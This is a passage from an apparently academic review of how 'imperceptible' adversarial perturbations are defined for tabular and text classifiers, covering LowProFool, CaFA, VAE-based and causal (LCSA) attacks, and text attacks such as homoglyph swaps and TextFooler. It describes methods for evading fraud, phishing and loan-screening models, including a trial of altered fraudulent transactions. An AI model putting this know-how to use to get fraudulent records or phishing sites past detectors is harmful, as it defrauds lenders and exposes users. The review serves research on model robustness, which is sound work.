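LowProFool succeeded about 95% of the time on three datasets and 86% on the fourth. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in $\ell_2$, but their weighted norm was 20% to 60% smaller.

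The smaller weighted norm is expected, since LowProFool minimises that quantity and DeepFool does not. If the weights are right, I find the success rates more impressive, because they suggest that an attacker can usually fool these networks even with a method that penalises changes to the most important columns.

The averages also leave out failed attacks. Ballet and colleagues expect LowProFool to fail on records where changing a heavily weighted column is the easiest way to cross the model's decision boundary. Including those records would probably have raised its average, and 14% of its attacks on Default Credit Card failed.

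### Correlation in place of an expert

Ballet and colleagues calculated the weights from the data instead of getting them from an expert. They used the absolute value of Pearson's correlation between each column and the label, which measures how closely the two follow a straight-line relationship. They chose it because it is simple and might reproduce an expert's intuition, and they noted that other choices were possible.

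Their printed formula for scaling the weights is

$$v = \frac{|\rho|}{\|\rho\|_2^2}$$

where $\rho$ lists the correlations. The accompanying text describes dividing by the norm itself to obtain a "unit vector", meaning one of length 1. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which do have length 1. The printed formula divides by 0.25 and gives 1.2 and 1.6, which have length 2. The discrepancy doesn't affect which attack scores better on a dataset, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. It does affect comparisons of weighted norms between datasets, and it changes how strong a given $\lambda$ is.

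A more serious problem is that the columns most correlated with the outcome may not be the ones an expert checks. If the youngest and oldest applicants both default more often than those in between, age may have almost no correlation with default. LowProFool could then change age with almost no penalty, even though a loan officer might look at it first. Conversely, officers might never have thought to check a column that predicts default well.

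Some columns never received a weight. LowProFool works only on numbers that it can change gradually, so Ballet and colleagues dropped every categorical column whose values have no natural order. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, prepared German Credit in a similar way and kept only 12 of its 20 columns. The purpose of the loan, which a reviewer could well want to check, is one of the dataset's categorical columns.

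### Why LowProFool looks bad on other metrics

He and colleagues judged LowProFool the most perceptible of the three unbounded attacks they tested. Against logistic regression on Diabetes, its average $\ell_2$ distance was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.19 for C&W. Ballet and colleagues expected LowProFool's perturbations to be larger by ordinary distance, so this result alone does not refute them. None of the metrics in the comparison weights columns by how closely an expert examines them, so a large change in an ignored column counts fully against the attack.

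The changes to two patients' records in the same study are harder to call imperceptible. Glucose and body mass index (BMI) have the most influence on the logistic regression model's diabetes prediction, and a doctor would surely look at both. For the first patient, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199 and BMI from 30.2 to 67.1. DeepFool, which isn't designed to avoid these columns, raised them only to 159.5 and 49.0.

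LowProFool also changed blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin and age more than DeepFool did, and it changed all six columns more for the second patient too. Its changes are therefore more perceptible than DeepFool's under any positive weights for those six columns. He and colleagues print only six of the eight columns, so the other two could in principle reverse this, but a doctor is unlikely to care more about them than about a BMI of 67.

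This is probably a failure of the attack as configured rather than of the definition. Both patients end up with exactly the same glucose and BMI, which suggests that LowProFool overshot and stopped at the edge of each column's range. It also ran with settings that He and colleagues chose for effectiveness and proximity, and proximity is unweighted. Still, a researcher who runs LowProFool can't assume that the result has a low profile.

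### Later ways of weighting columns

Ballet and colleagues' weights stand for the expert's view of importance, but they come from the same data as the model. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separated the columns that reviewers check from those that matter to the model. Their norm is

$$n = \left\|p\left(\alpha h + \beta\left[(1-h)(1-v) + hv\right]\right)\right\|_\gamma$$

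Here $p$ is the perturbation, $h$ is 1 for a column that reviewers check and 0 for any other, and $v$ is the column's importance to the model. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two considerations, and $\gamma$ selects the type of norm. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the weights are as follows.

| | Important to the model ($v = 0.9$) | Unimportant to the model ($v = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
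| Reviewers check it | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Reviewers ignore it | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The bottom row shows that this measure no longer depends only on perceptibility. Reviewers ignore both columns, yet changing one is penalized nine times as much as changing the other. Cartella and colleagues designed the measure this way to steer the attack away from changes that would hardly affect the model.

They tested the norm on German Credit with three attacks that need no gradients, against a tree-based model. All three succeeded on every application, with or without the norm. With the norm, the Boundary attack altered 214 checked fields across all the applications, down 64% from 592. The reductions were much smaller for HopSkipJump (554 to 465) and ZOO (159 to 133). Even without the norm, ZOO altered fewer checked fields than Boundary did with it, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the weighting.

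Cartella and colleagues had no data on which columns investigators check. They assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20, including the loan's purpose and amount. One of their perturbations changes only the status of the applicant's checking account, and they call it "highly imperceptible". That seems doubtful, since a bank that holds the account can look up its status.

In a separate trial, they submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system accepted six automatically, without human review, so the trial provides no evidence about what a reviewer would have noticed.

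Erdemir and colleagues also used each column's correlation $\rho$ with the label, but to train models to resist attacks. One of their methods allows larger perturbations in columns that correlate more strongly with the label. It requires $\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Omega$ gives each column a weight proportional to $1/|\rho|$. If salary has a correlation of 0.9 and pets 0.1, salary may change nine times as much as pets, whereas Ballet and colleagues' norm reverses that ratio.

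They tested their models on 155 adversarial examples that LowProFool had produced from German Credit. Training with unequal limits worked better than training with equal ones at every perturbation size they tried. They were surprised that the correlation-based version was the best of the unequal methods at only two sizes. But that version prepares the model for large changes in the columns that LowProFool tries to avoid changing, which makes the result less surprising.

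*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) also targets the most important columns, but the changes can still go unnoticed in its main application, phishing websites. Each column in the data is a measurement that software extracts from a site. Visitors see only the page, so the altered sites look identical to the originals. Weighting columns by an expert's attention therefore makes sense only if an expert reads the record.

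### What reviewers look at

Research on lending offers some evidence that reviewers verify important columns. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, takes its questions from the work of real loan officers. Each question concerns 60 days of bank transactions and sometimes the application form, which summarises the applicant's employment, assets and debts. An officer with both documents can compare the stated salary with the payments received, so she can catch a false salary without seeing the unaltered application. A bank statement is much less likely to reveal a false number of pets.

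But how carefully an expert checks a column can depend on the expert's incentives. In an experiment with commercial bank loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, found that stronger performance pay made officers put more effort into screening, and that deferring the pay weakened this effect. The same false salary might therefore get past an officer at one bank but not at another, and a weight calculated from the dataset cannot reflect that difference.

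Researchers could measure attention directly instead of inferring it from correlations. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* used information boards, which record what a person chooses to look at, and asked experienced officers to think aloud as they made loan decisions. It tested whether officers behave like consumers, who, when they have a lot of information to compare, tend to reject any option that falls short on a single criterion. If officers do behave this way, raising a salary from just below the bank's minimum to just above it would matter far more to them than a larger rise well above the minimum, but a weighted norm would score the larger rise as more perceptible.

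## Imperceptible as a plausible record

A loan officer who receives an altered application normally has no original to compare it with, so she can only judge whether such an applicant could exist. Several research groups have therefore argued that a perturbation is imperceptible if its result could pass for a genuine record, however much it differs from the original. Under this definition, an attacker may add 20 years to an applicant's age as long as the age group, the employment history and every other related column change to match.

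In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) argue most directly that imperceptibility in tables should depend on whether the columns still fit together, not on the size of the perturbation. For example, an applicant might raise her reported income just enough to cross the bank's threshold. That small edit will look false if her other financial figures imply the old income.

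Taken literally, the definition permits too much. An attacker could replace a refused application with a copy of a stranger's approved one. The new record would be plausible because it describes a real person, but the right answer would probably have changed too. Researchers who build attacks on this idea therefore also limit or penalise distance from the original record. *CaFA* lets each ordered column move by 1/30 of its range, while *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) allows half the range in its main experiments. For a column of ages from 18 to 90, that is 2.4 years in *CaFA* and 36 years in *Ripple Perturbations*.

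### Rules that people write down

The most direct way to define which records could be genuine is to list rules about ranges, immutable columns and relations between columns. The datasets that Zhou and colleagues use have examples of each. In data on phishing websites, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. In records of network traffic, a packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes. In loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, 19 columns that the lender controls must stay unchanged.

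An attack can turn each such rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the record moves away from it. For the loan record whose stated total debt was €5,000 too low, a penalty on that gap pushes the search towards a total that adds up. Penalties may leave small violations, so the attack can instead pass the record to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying every rule exactly and fails if it finds none.

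Anyone can check the reason for a written rule, but somebody has to think of the rule first. The network traffic dataset has 360 rules for 756 columns. The malware dataset has seven rules for 24,222 columns, so a record can obey all seven without describing a program that would run.

Rules that people write down can also be slightly wrong. *CaFA* judges other rules against four "golden" rules for a bank's marketing data, which earlier researchers had derived from the dataset. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the records, so it would wrongly rule out about 90 of the 45,000 clients. Another requires administrative staff to have a secondary education. *CaFA* reports no exceptions, but a clerk could easily have a university degree.

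### Rules that software finds in the data

To avoid writing rules by hand, *CaFA* mines them from the training data in the form of denial constraints. A denial constraint lists statements about a pair of records, $x$ and $x'$, that can't all be true at once:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \neg\,(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_k)$$

Each $p$ compares a column of one record with the same column of the other, using $=$, $\neq$, $<$, $>$, $\leq$ or $\geq$. In a tax table, a constraint might forbid one person from having a higher income but a lower tax bracket than another. An altered record breaks the constraint if it forms a forbidden pair with any of the training records chosen for comparison. The mining software allows each constraint a violation rate of up to 1%, so that one mistyped record doesn't eliminate a useful constraint.

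The attack then perturbs the record with a version of projected gradient descent that scales each step to the column's range and rounds values in whole-number columns. An optional extension repeats this, freezing the least useful column each time, which can halve the number of altered columns. Finally, a solver allows at most half of the columns to change and searches for values that satisfy all the mined rules.

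*CaFA* judges a set of rules by two measures. Completeness is the share of genuine, unseen records that satisfy every rule. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. To measure soundness, *CaFA* takes genuine records that satisfy the mined rules, changes a value in each to break a golden rule, and counts how many then break a mined rule too. The results for the bank data show that achieving both is hard. The first row uses an older rule-learning algorithm by Leslie Valiant, and the others use denial constraints.

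| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Best balance | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set catches every broken record but rejects 86% of the bank's real clients. Even the most balanced set rejects about one real client in nine and misses a quarter of the broken records.

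The choice of rules greatly affects how vulnerable a model appears. *CaFA* counts an attack as a feasible success if the model gets the altered record wrong and the record satisfies all the rules. On the bank data, the feasible success rate was about 78% with a poor set of rules and about 30% with a good one. Part of this drop is desirable because the better rules exclude impossible clients. But they also exclude more possible clients, so 30% may understate what a real attacker could do.

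The researchers also tried to turn altered records back into working web pages. They took 11 real phishing sites, computed each site's column values, ran the attack, and edited the site by hand to match the result. For one site, the altered record had an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and a function that sends form data by email. They put that function in code that never runs, so visitors saw the same page as before. At best, they could edit about 55% of the sites this way and evade the detector.

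The mined rules did not help in this trial. Attacks that only kept the number of altered columns low did just as well. The software had found coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed finer ones, such as that the shares of two kinds of link on a page can't add up to more than 100%. Adjusting a record to satisfy the mined rules could therefore break a real rule that the software had missed.

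### Staying close to the data

A rule gives a yes or no answer, but plausibility comes in degrees. In their 2025 paper on tabular attacks, He and colleagues train a variational autoencoder (VAE) to learn what records in a dataset usually look like. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses a record into a code $z$ of 8 or 16 numbers. The other half, the decoder $D$, rebuilds the record from the code. Because the decoder has only ever learned to produce records like those in the dataset, He and colleagues alter the code instead of the record and let the decoder turn the result into a new row:

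$$\text{minimise } \lambda \max\Big(f_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(\tilde{x}),\; 0\Big) + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \tilde{x} = D(z + \delta)$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's score for label $i$ and $y$ is the true label. The first term falls to zero once a wrong label scores at least as high as the true one, and the second keeps the change to the code small. The formula does not directly limit the change to the record itself.

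They test whether an altered record still belongs to the dataset by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from its code to the centre of the training codes, the same kind of distance used in the earlier deviation metric. If that distance exceeds a threshold, they call the record an outlier. Their main score, the in-distribution success rate, multiplies the attack success rate by the share of records that are not outliers. The table compares their attack with FGSM on a neural network.

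| Dataset | FGSM: success / outliers / in-distribution success | VAE attack: success / outliers / in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% / 78.2% / 20.8% | 51.0% / 16.5% / 42.6% |
| Phishing | 94.6% / 100% / 0% | 98.0% / 17.8% / 80.6% |
| German Credit | 98.7% / 78.0% / 21.7% | 9.4% / 0% / 9.4% |
| Electricity | 59.6% / 0% / 59.6% | 80.2% / 3.0% / 77.8% |
| Pen digits | 77.0% / 0% / 77.0% | 90.8% / 5.5% / 85.8% |
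| Forest cover | 92.4% / 100% / 0% | 88.7% / 36.1% / 56.7% |

On the phishing and forest data, FGSM fools the model almost every time but produces only outliers. The VAE attack performs best on five datasets but fails on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. On that dataset, the VAE reconstructs just 74% of categorical values correctly, so on average nearly three of a record's 11 categorical values are wrong before any attack.

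The scores depend on some doubtful steps. The VAE that generates the altered records also produces the codes used to judge them, which favours attacks that work through it. The outlier test, as printed, compares a distance with a threshold meant for a squared distance. For a code of 16 numbers, the threshold is 26.3, but the limit for the unsquared distance should be its square root, 5.1. If the experiments followed the printed formula, records could lie five times as far out as intended before they counted as outliers. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that successful and failed attacks produce outliers equally often. If half the attacks succeed and half the records are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share of attacks that succeed and stay within the distribution could be anything from 0% to 50%.

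### Coherence with the other columns and with the new label

Itzhakev and colleagues repair individual columns instead of generating a whole record. For each column that depends on others, they train a regression model on genuine records to predict its value. When an attack alters the other columns, the prediction replaces the old value. This helps when the attacker knows that a dependency exists but doesn't know the formula. Five of the 74 columns in their intensive care dataset of 83,978 patients depend on others. These include components of a clinical severity score that hospitals calculate partly from measurements the dataset lacks. Someone has to identify the dependent columns before the method can be used, and it can't handle columns with circular dependencies.

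Itzhakev and colleagues train a separate anomaly detector on the genuine records of each class, whereas an ordinary detector learns from all genuine records together. They then test the finished record with the detector for the class that the model now predicts. Suppose that small changes lead a model to approve an applicant with a very low income. Her record may be unusual among approved applicants even if it looks ordinary among all applicants. The 2026 journal version presents this class-specific comparison as a way to catch subtle changes that a comparison with the whole dataset would miss.

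The study uses two detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random points and flags records that it can separate from the rest in a few splits. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record, and flags it if the reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average. A further check uses SHAP, which divides a model's output into a contribution from each column. A record counts as anomalous if any column's contribution falls outside its range for genuine training records in the same class. The study applies these tests to seven attacks on four tree-based models, using the intensive care data and two other datasets.

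Comparing a record with its new class is in tension with the requirement that an adversarial example keep its true label. An applicant who still deserves a refusal should look somewhat out of place among approved applicants. If she fits in perfectly, she may deserve approval.

### Changes that carry through to other columns

Many relations between columns run in one direction. A higher income puts a person in a higher tax bracket, but assigning her to a higher bracket doesn't raise her income. Zhou and colleagues argue that mined rules cover only a few such relations and that VAEs ignore their direction. Their attack, LCSA (Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack), uses a structural causal model. This is a diagram of arrows between columns, with an equation that produces each column from its "parents", the columns whose arrows lead to it:

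$$x_j = f_j(x_{\text{PA}_j}, Z_j)$$

$\text{PA}_j$ stands for the parents of column $j$, and $Z_j$ is random noise. From these equations one can calculate how surprising a record is. The measure is its negative log-likelihood, which adds up how unlikely each column is, given its parents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log p(x_j \mid x_{\text{PA}_j})$$

LCSA allows an altered record $\tilde{x}$ only if it meets two conditions:

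$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \leq \gamma$$

The first is the familiar limit on distance. The second limits how much more surprising the record may become.

One of the synthetic datasets in the study starts with the link $x_2 = 2x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with a mean of 0 and a second parameter of 0.01, taken here as the variance. For this link, the negative log-likelihood is a constant plus $(x_2 - 2x_1)^2 / (2 \times 0.01)$. A record with $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = 2.0$ fits the equation exactly, so the second part is zero. If an attacker raises $x_1$ to 1.1 and leaves $x_2$ at 2.0, the equation predicts 2.2, and the record misses it by 0.2:

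$$\frac{(2.0 - 2.2)^2}{2 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.04}{0.02} = 2$$

A rise of 2 makes the record about 7.4 times less likely. If the attacker also moves $x_2$ to 2.2, the record fits the equation again and the rise is zero. But this second perturbation is larger, with an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.22 compared with 0.10. A limit on distance therefore favours the first perturbation, which breaks the equation, while a limit on likelihood favours the second.

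LCSA makes the matching change automatically. It calculates the total change to each column as

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \big[f_j(\tilde{x}_{\text{PA}_j}) - f_j(x_{\text{PA}_j})\big]$$

where $\nu_j$ is the part that the attack chooses and the bracket is the change that the causal model predicts from the altered parents. Zhou and colleagues call this the ripple. In practice they average the bracket over ten causal models, each learned from a different random sample of the data. The ripple also preserves a record's individual quirks. If $x_2$ had started at 2.05, the ripple would move it to 2.25. Itzhakev and colleagues' regression method would set it to the predicted 2.2, and if an attacker did this to many records, they might look suspiciously regular.

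Direction matters less for the finished record than the argument for LCSA suggests. An officer who sees an income and a tax bracket that don't match can't tell which one the attacker changed. The probability of a combination is also the same whether one calculates the bracket from the income or the income from the bracket, provided both calculations are correct. The arrows are useful for choosing which values to adjust, but an accurate undirected model would define a plausible record just as well.

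Zhou and colleagues compared LCSA with six other attacks in 50 settings, which combined five real datasets, five neural networks and two distance norms. They report that LCSA left the model with the lowest accuracy in 45 settings, 41 outright and four tied. The ties are on the network traffic data, where no attack lowered the model's accuracy. On the phishing data, LCSA cut one network's accuracy from 93.6% to 2.1%, while the best rival cut it to 11.3%.

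The comparison also favours LCSA because it counts an altered record as a failed attack if the record breaks the limit $\gamma$, as measured by LCSA's own causal models. The other attacks were not designed to satisfy those models. The limit is also fairly loose. It equals the median surprise score in the training data, so a typical record's score can double without breaking it.

The synthetic data provide a fairer test because the true equations are known. On the dataset that begins with $x_2 = 2x_1$, LCSA's records deviated from the equations by an average of 0.14, compared with 1.59 for CAPGD, a gradient attack designed for tables with rules. LCSA was slightly less successful, leaving the classifier with 13.9% accuracy, compared with 8.3% for CAPGD. With some arrows in the learned causal models reversed, LCSA could still fool the classifier, but its records departed much further from the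 true equations. An attacker with a wrong causal model may therefore succeed without noticing that the records have become implausible.

### Impossible records that pass

The same study checked the attacks in two ways that don't rely on LCSA's causal models. It counted how many altered records broke at least one hand-written rule, and how many successful alterations an isolation forest flagged. Each cell below gives the share that broke a rule, then the share flagged, for three of the attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit.

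| Dataset | VAE attack | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38.2% / 48.1% | 23.6% / 32.7% | 4.1% / 19.4% |
| Lending Club | 45.6% / 59.4% | 52.1% / 21.3% | 22.6% / 10.3% |
| Network traffic | 75.4% / 79.8% | 63.2% / 73.7% | 51.5% / 52.9% |
| Intensive care | 42.9% / 92.7% | 42.3% / 63.2% | 13.1% / 33.7% |
| Malware | 32.8% / 55.3% | 22.1% / 39.7% | 7.5% / 23.2% |

LCSA does best throughout, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't only a result of self-evaluation. But more than half of its network traffic records break a rule, so a record can be likely under a learned model and still be impossible. CaFA's rule-violation figures may be too high, because the check used each attack's output before any final correction, which is when CaFA enforces its mined rules.

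The VAE attack's 38.2% on the phishing data can be compared with a result from He and colleagues, who used the same collection of 11,430 web addresses. Their own test flagged between 8% and 18% of the attack's records as outliers, depending on the model. The two studies prepared the columns differently and attacked different models. Even so, the gap suggests that many records that count as normal under the VAE can't exist.

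Rules and detectors can also rank attacks in opposite orders. On the Lending Club data, CaFA's records broke more rules than the VAE attack's, but the isolation forest flagged only about a third as many of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat feasibility and plausibility as separate concerns in their 2025 review and describe many of the field's concepts as "still unsettled".

### Genuine records that fail

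Mined rules reject some genuine records because real people can be unusual. The bank's best-balanced rules reject 11.7% of genuine clients, and the corresponding rules for the Adult census data reject 15.3%. If the bank screened 1,000 genuine clients and ten forged records that each break a golden rule, it would flag about 117 genuine clients and seven or eight forgeries. Only about 6% of the flagged records would be forged, and an employee who investigated them would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

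The SHAP check has a similar problem because it examines many columns at once, so a genuine record can fall outside the previous range in at least one of them. Itzhakev and colleagues' Twitter dataset contains 544 hateful users and 115 columns. If a column's contributions vary continuously, a new genuine user in that class has a 2 in 545 chance of setting a new highest or lowest value in that column. If the columns were independent, about a third of new genuine users would do so in at least one of the 115. The actual figure is probably lower, because columns are related and tree-based models often repeat the same contributions.

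An attacker may start from the record of an unusual but genuine client and alter it to describe another unusual client who could easily exist. If a rule set or detector rejects the altered record, the evaluation counts the attack as a failure and overstates the model's robustness.

### Plausible to a detector or to a person

The evaluations of CaFA, the VAE attack and LCSA don't measure what human readers notice, which may well differ from what a detector flags. A loan officer can't compare an application with thousands of mined rules, so she may accept a record that software would reject. She may also reject a record that software would accept, because she knows things that the dataset doesn't contain. For example, a debt total that is €5,000 too low may give a learned model only a moderately rare combination of numbers, while an officer who adds up the debts knows that the total is false.

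Itzhakev and colleagues reply that asking experts is "neither objective, scalable, nor practical", since somebody would have to judge each record separately. In many systems, such as phishing filters, no person reads the record. When software is the only observer, a software test is appropriate, but its result applies only to the software used. LCSA's records got past one isolation forest about 90% of the time on the Lending Club data, but a bank with a different detector can't rely on that figure.

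Defenders can also say that the definition only needs to exclude records that nobody should believe. *CaFA* makes this argument when it predicts that its results will improve as database researchers find better rules. The argument works well for arithmetic and for limits set by a file format or a law, because a record that breaks one of these is false regardless of the other data. It works less well for mined rules and learned distributions, which can reject a 40-year-old student merely because the bank has few of them.

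## Imperceptible in text: same appearance or same meaning

Text such as a film review has no related fields that must agree, so the consistency rules for tables are of little use. Researchers instead consider what a reader would see or understand. Morris (2020) distinguishes two definitions in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. Visual imperceptibility requires the altered text to look the same as the original, or close enough that someone reading quickly would miss the difference. Semantic imperceptibility requires it to mean the same, even if every word is different. Replacing "film" with "movie" is semantically imperceptible but not visually imperceptible.

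### Text that looks the same

A computer stores text as numerical codes, and a font turns the codes into shapes. Different codes can produce the same shape, as with the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) defines an imperceptible perturbation as a change to the codes that either leaves the text looking exactly the same in a program that follows the display standards, or alters it too subtly for the average reader to notice in common fonts. In the second case, the paper also allows a substitute for the reader, such as a limit on how much any pixel differs between images of the two texts.

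The pixel limit applies the image definition to text and keeps its main advantage: it hides the change even in a side-by-side test and also preserves the label. None of the definitions for tables does both.

The definition depends on the display, though. A lowercase "l" and a capital "I" look alike in many fonts but not all. The definition also assumes that the observer is a person looking at a screen, whereas software can distinguish the two texts by comparing their character codes.

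Misspellings are harder to classify. Morris counts typing errors that a fast reader may overlook as visually imperceptible, but Boucher and colleagues exclude them because they look out of place. A misspelling can also count as preserving meaning, since a reader who notices it usually still knows which word the writer meant. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), which draws on misspellings that people really wrote, treats the two justifications as separate requirements. The meaning must survive, and the text must have "stealthiness", meaning that neither human examiners nor defensive software are likely to recognise it as machine-altered and remove it. According to the same paper, researchers who developed earlier character-level attacks generally assumed, without testing, that the meaning survived.

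### Why counting edits is not enough

Attacks that aim for visual imperceptibility usually limit the edit distance. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Calculating it doesn't require a language model. With some training methods, one can also prove that a model's answer stays the same for every text within a given distance. In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao and Xu (2022) give a semantic reason for keeping edits few, as they expect smaller changes to preserve the meaning better.

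That expectation is reasonable on average, but individual cases can go badly wrong:

| Change | Edit distance | Looks the same? | Means the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin "a" → Cyrillic "a" | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "recommended" → "recomended" | 1 | Nearly | Yes |
| "now recommended" → "not recommended" | 1 | Nearly | No, the opposite |
| "not recommended" → "skip it" | 15 | No | Yes |

Edit distance doesn't reliably measure changes in meaning or appearance. A limit of one edit permits the reversal in the third row but forbids the faithful paraphrase in the fourth. Replacing every letter of a review with an identical-looking character would produce a large edit distance, but readers would see no difference.

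Counting words instead of characters doesn't solve the problem, since "now" and "not" are also a single word apart. The Jaccard coefficient, another measure in Zhang and colleagues' survey, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"The critic hated the director" and "the director hated the critic" have a coefficient of 1, the highest possible, because the measure ignores word order.

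### Four groups of constraints

Earlier in 2020, Morris had worked with four co-authors on a broader scheme. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, start from the premise that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. *Bad Characters* later supplied exceptions, but the premise holds for anyone who replaces visible words. They conclude that an adversarial text should achieve the attacker's goal $G$ against the model $F$ while satisfying a list of yes-or-no constraints:

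$$G(F, x^{\text{adv}}) \;\wedge\; C_1(x, x^{\text{adv}}) \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; C_n(x, x^{\text{adv}})$$

They sort the constraints into four groups and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Group | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
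| Overlap | Few characters change | Garbled spelling, such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

An attack need not satisfy all four. Misspelling words makes a text less grammatical, and paraphrasing whole sentences reduces its overlap with the original. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a child's homework could look strange in an academic paper.

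In a single-view test, an observer can judge only whether a text is grammatical and whether it looks suspicious, so a fluent review that says the opposite of the original would pass.

Researchers mostly use the semantic constraint to keep the correct label the same, but an edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

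### How software checks them

In tests by Morris and colleagues, one search method queried the model more than 3,000 times per review, so the constraints have to be checked automatically.

To check meaning, attacks use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

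$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Two vectors $u$ and $v$ that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, and the attack accepts an edit if the similarity is at least some threshold. When both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u,v)}$, so a similarity of at least 0.98 is the same as an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.2. The semantic definition is therefore also a limit on distance, but a trained model determines which texts are close together.

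Attacks often compare the swapped words in the same way. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, so "good" can be close to "bad". Researchers therefore built counter-fitted vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart.

The threshold then defines "same meaning", and it varies widely between attacks. TextFooler, a well-known attack from 2019, replaces words with synonyms until the model's answer changes. TFAdjusted is a stricter version by Morris and colleagues, who chose its thresholds by asking people to rate examples. TextBugger changes characters as well as words.

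| Attack | Minimum similarity of swapped words | Minimum similarity of whole text |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Not stated | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The values in the last column aren't all on the same scale, because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder from the other two. Morris notes that a score of 0.8 from one similarity model may correspond to about 0.5 from another. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) still limits altered emails by cosine similarity, and gives scores of 0.992 for a close variant of an email and 0.735 for a less similar one.

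A fixed threshold is also more lenient for long texts. As a crude model, suppose an encoder averages the vectors of a text's words, and the words are all unrelated. Swapping one word out of $n$ then gives a similarity of $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.90 for a ten-word review and 0.98 for a fifty-word one. Under a threshold of 0.98, the long review could lose its only "not" and still pass. Real encoders are more sensitive than this, but Morris confirms that a single swap matters less as the text grows. TextFooler compensates by comparing only the 15 words around each swap.

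Grammar is easier to check automatically. TFAdjusted runs every edit through LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules, and rejects any edit that adds an error. TextFooler made such an error when it changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool has trouble with some research datasets because their creators lowercased the text and separated the punctuation from the words.

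A language model can also measure how well a new word fits its context. Morris used GPT-2 for this and rejected any replacement whose log-probability was at least 2.0 lower than the original word's. If those are natural logarithms, the new word must be more than about one seventh as likely as the original. This check catches clumsy wording but not a change of meaning, since "hate" fits most sentences about as well as "love".

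Non-suspicion is the least automated of the four. Morris and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate original texts from altered ones, but TFAdjusted doesn't have one and relies on the similarity and grammar checks to remove suspicious texts too.

### Limits before and after a substitution

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, point out that these checks operate at two stages. Pre-transformation constraints determine which edits an attack may propose at all. For example, it may have to choose from a list of synonyms, keep the part of speech, and leave words such as "the" alone. These rules define a set $\mathcal{A}$ of available texts. A distance constraint then accepts or rejects each finished candidate $\tilde{x}$:

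$$\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{G}(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

A common choice for $\mathcal{G}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts.

Both stages are useful because a listed synonym can match a sense of the word that the writer didn't intend. One review in Morris and colleagues' data praises a film's "clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens", but "smithereens" is a synonym for "bits" only in the sense of shattered pieces. With its stricter limits, TFAdjusted used "clever traits" instead, and the model's prediction still changed from negative to positive.

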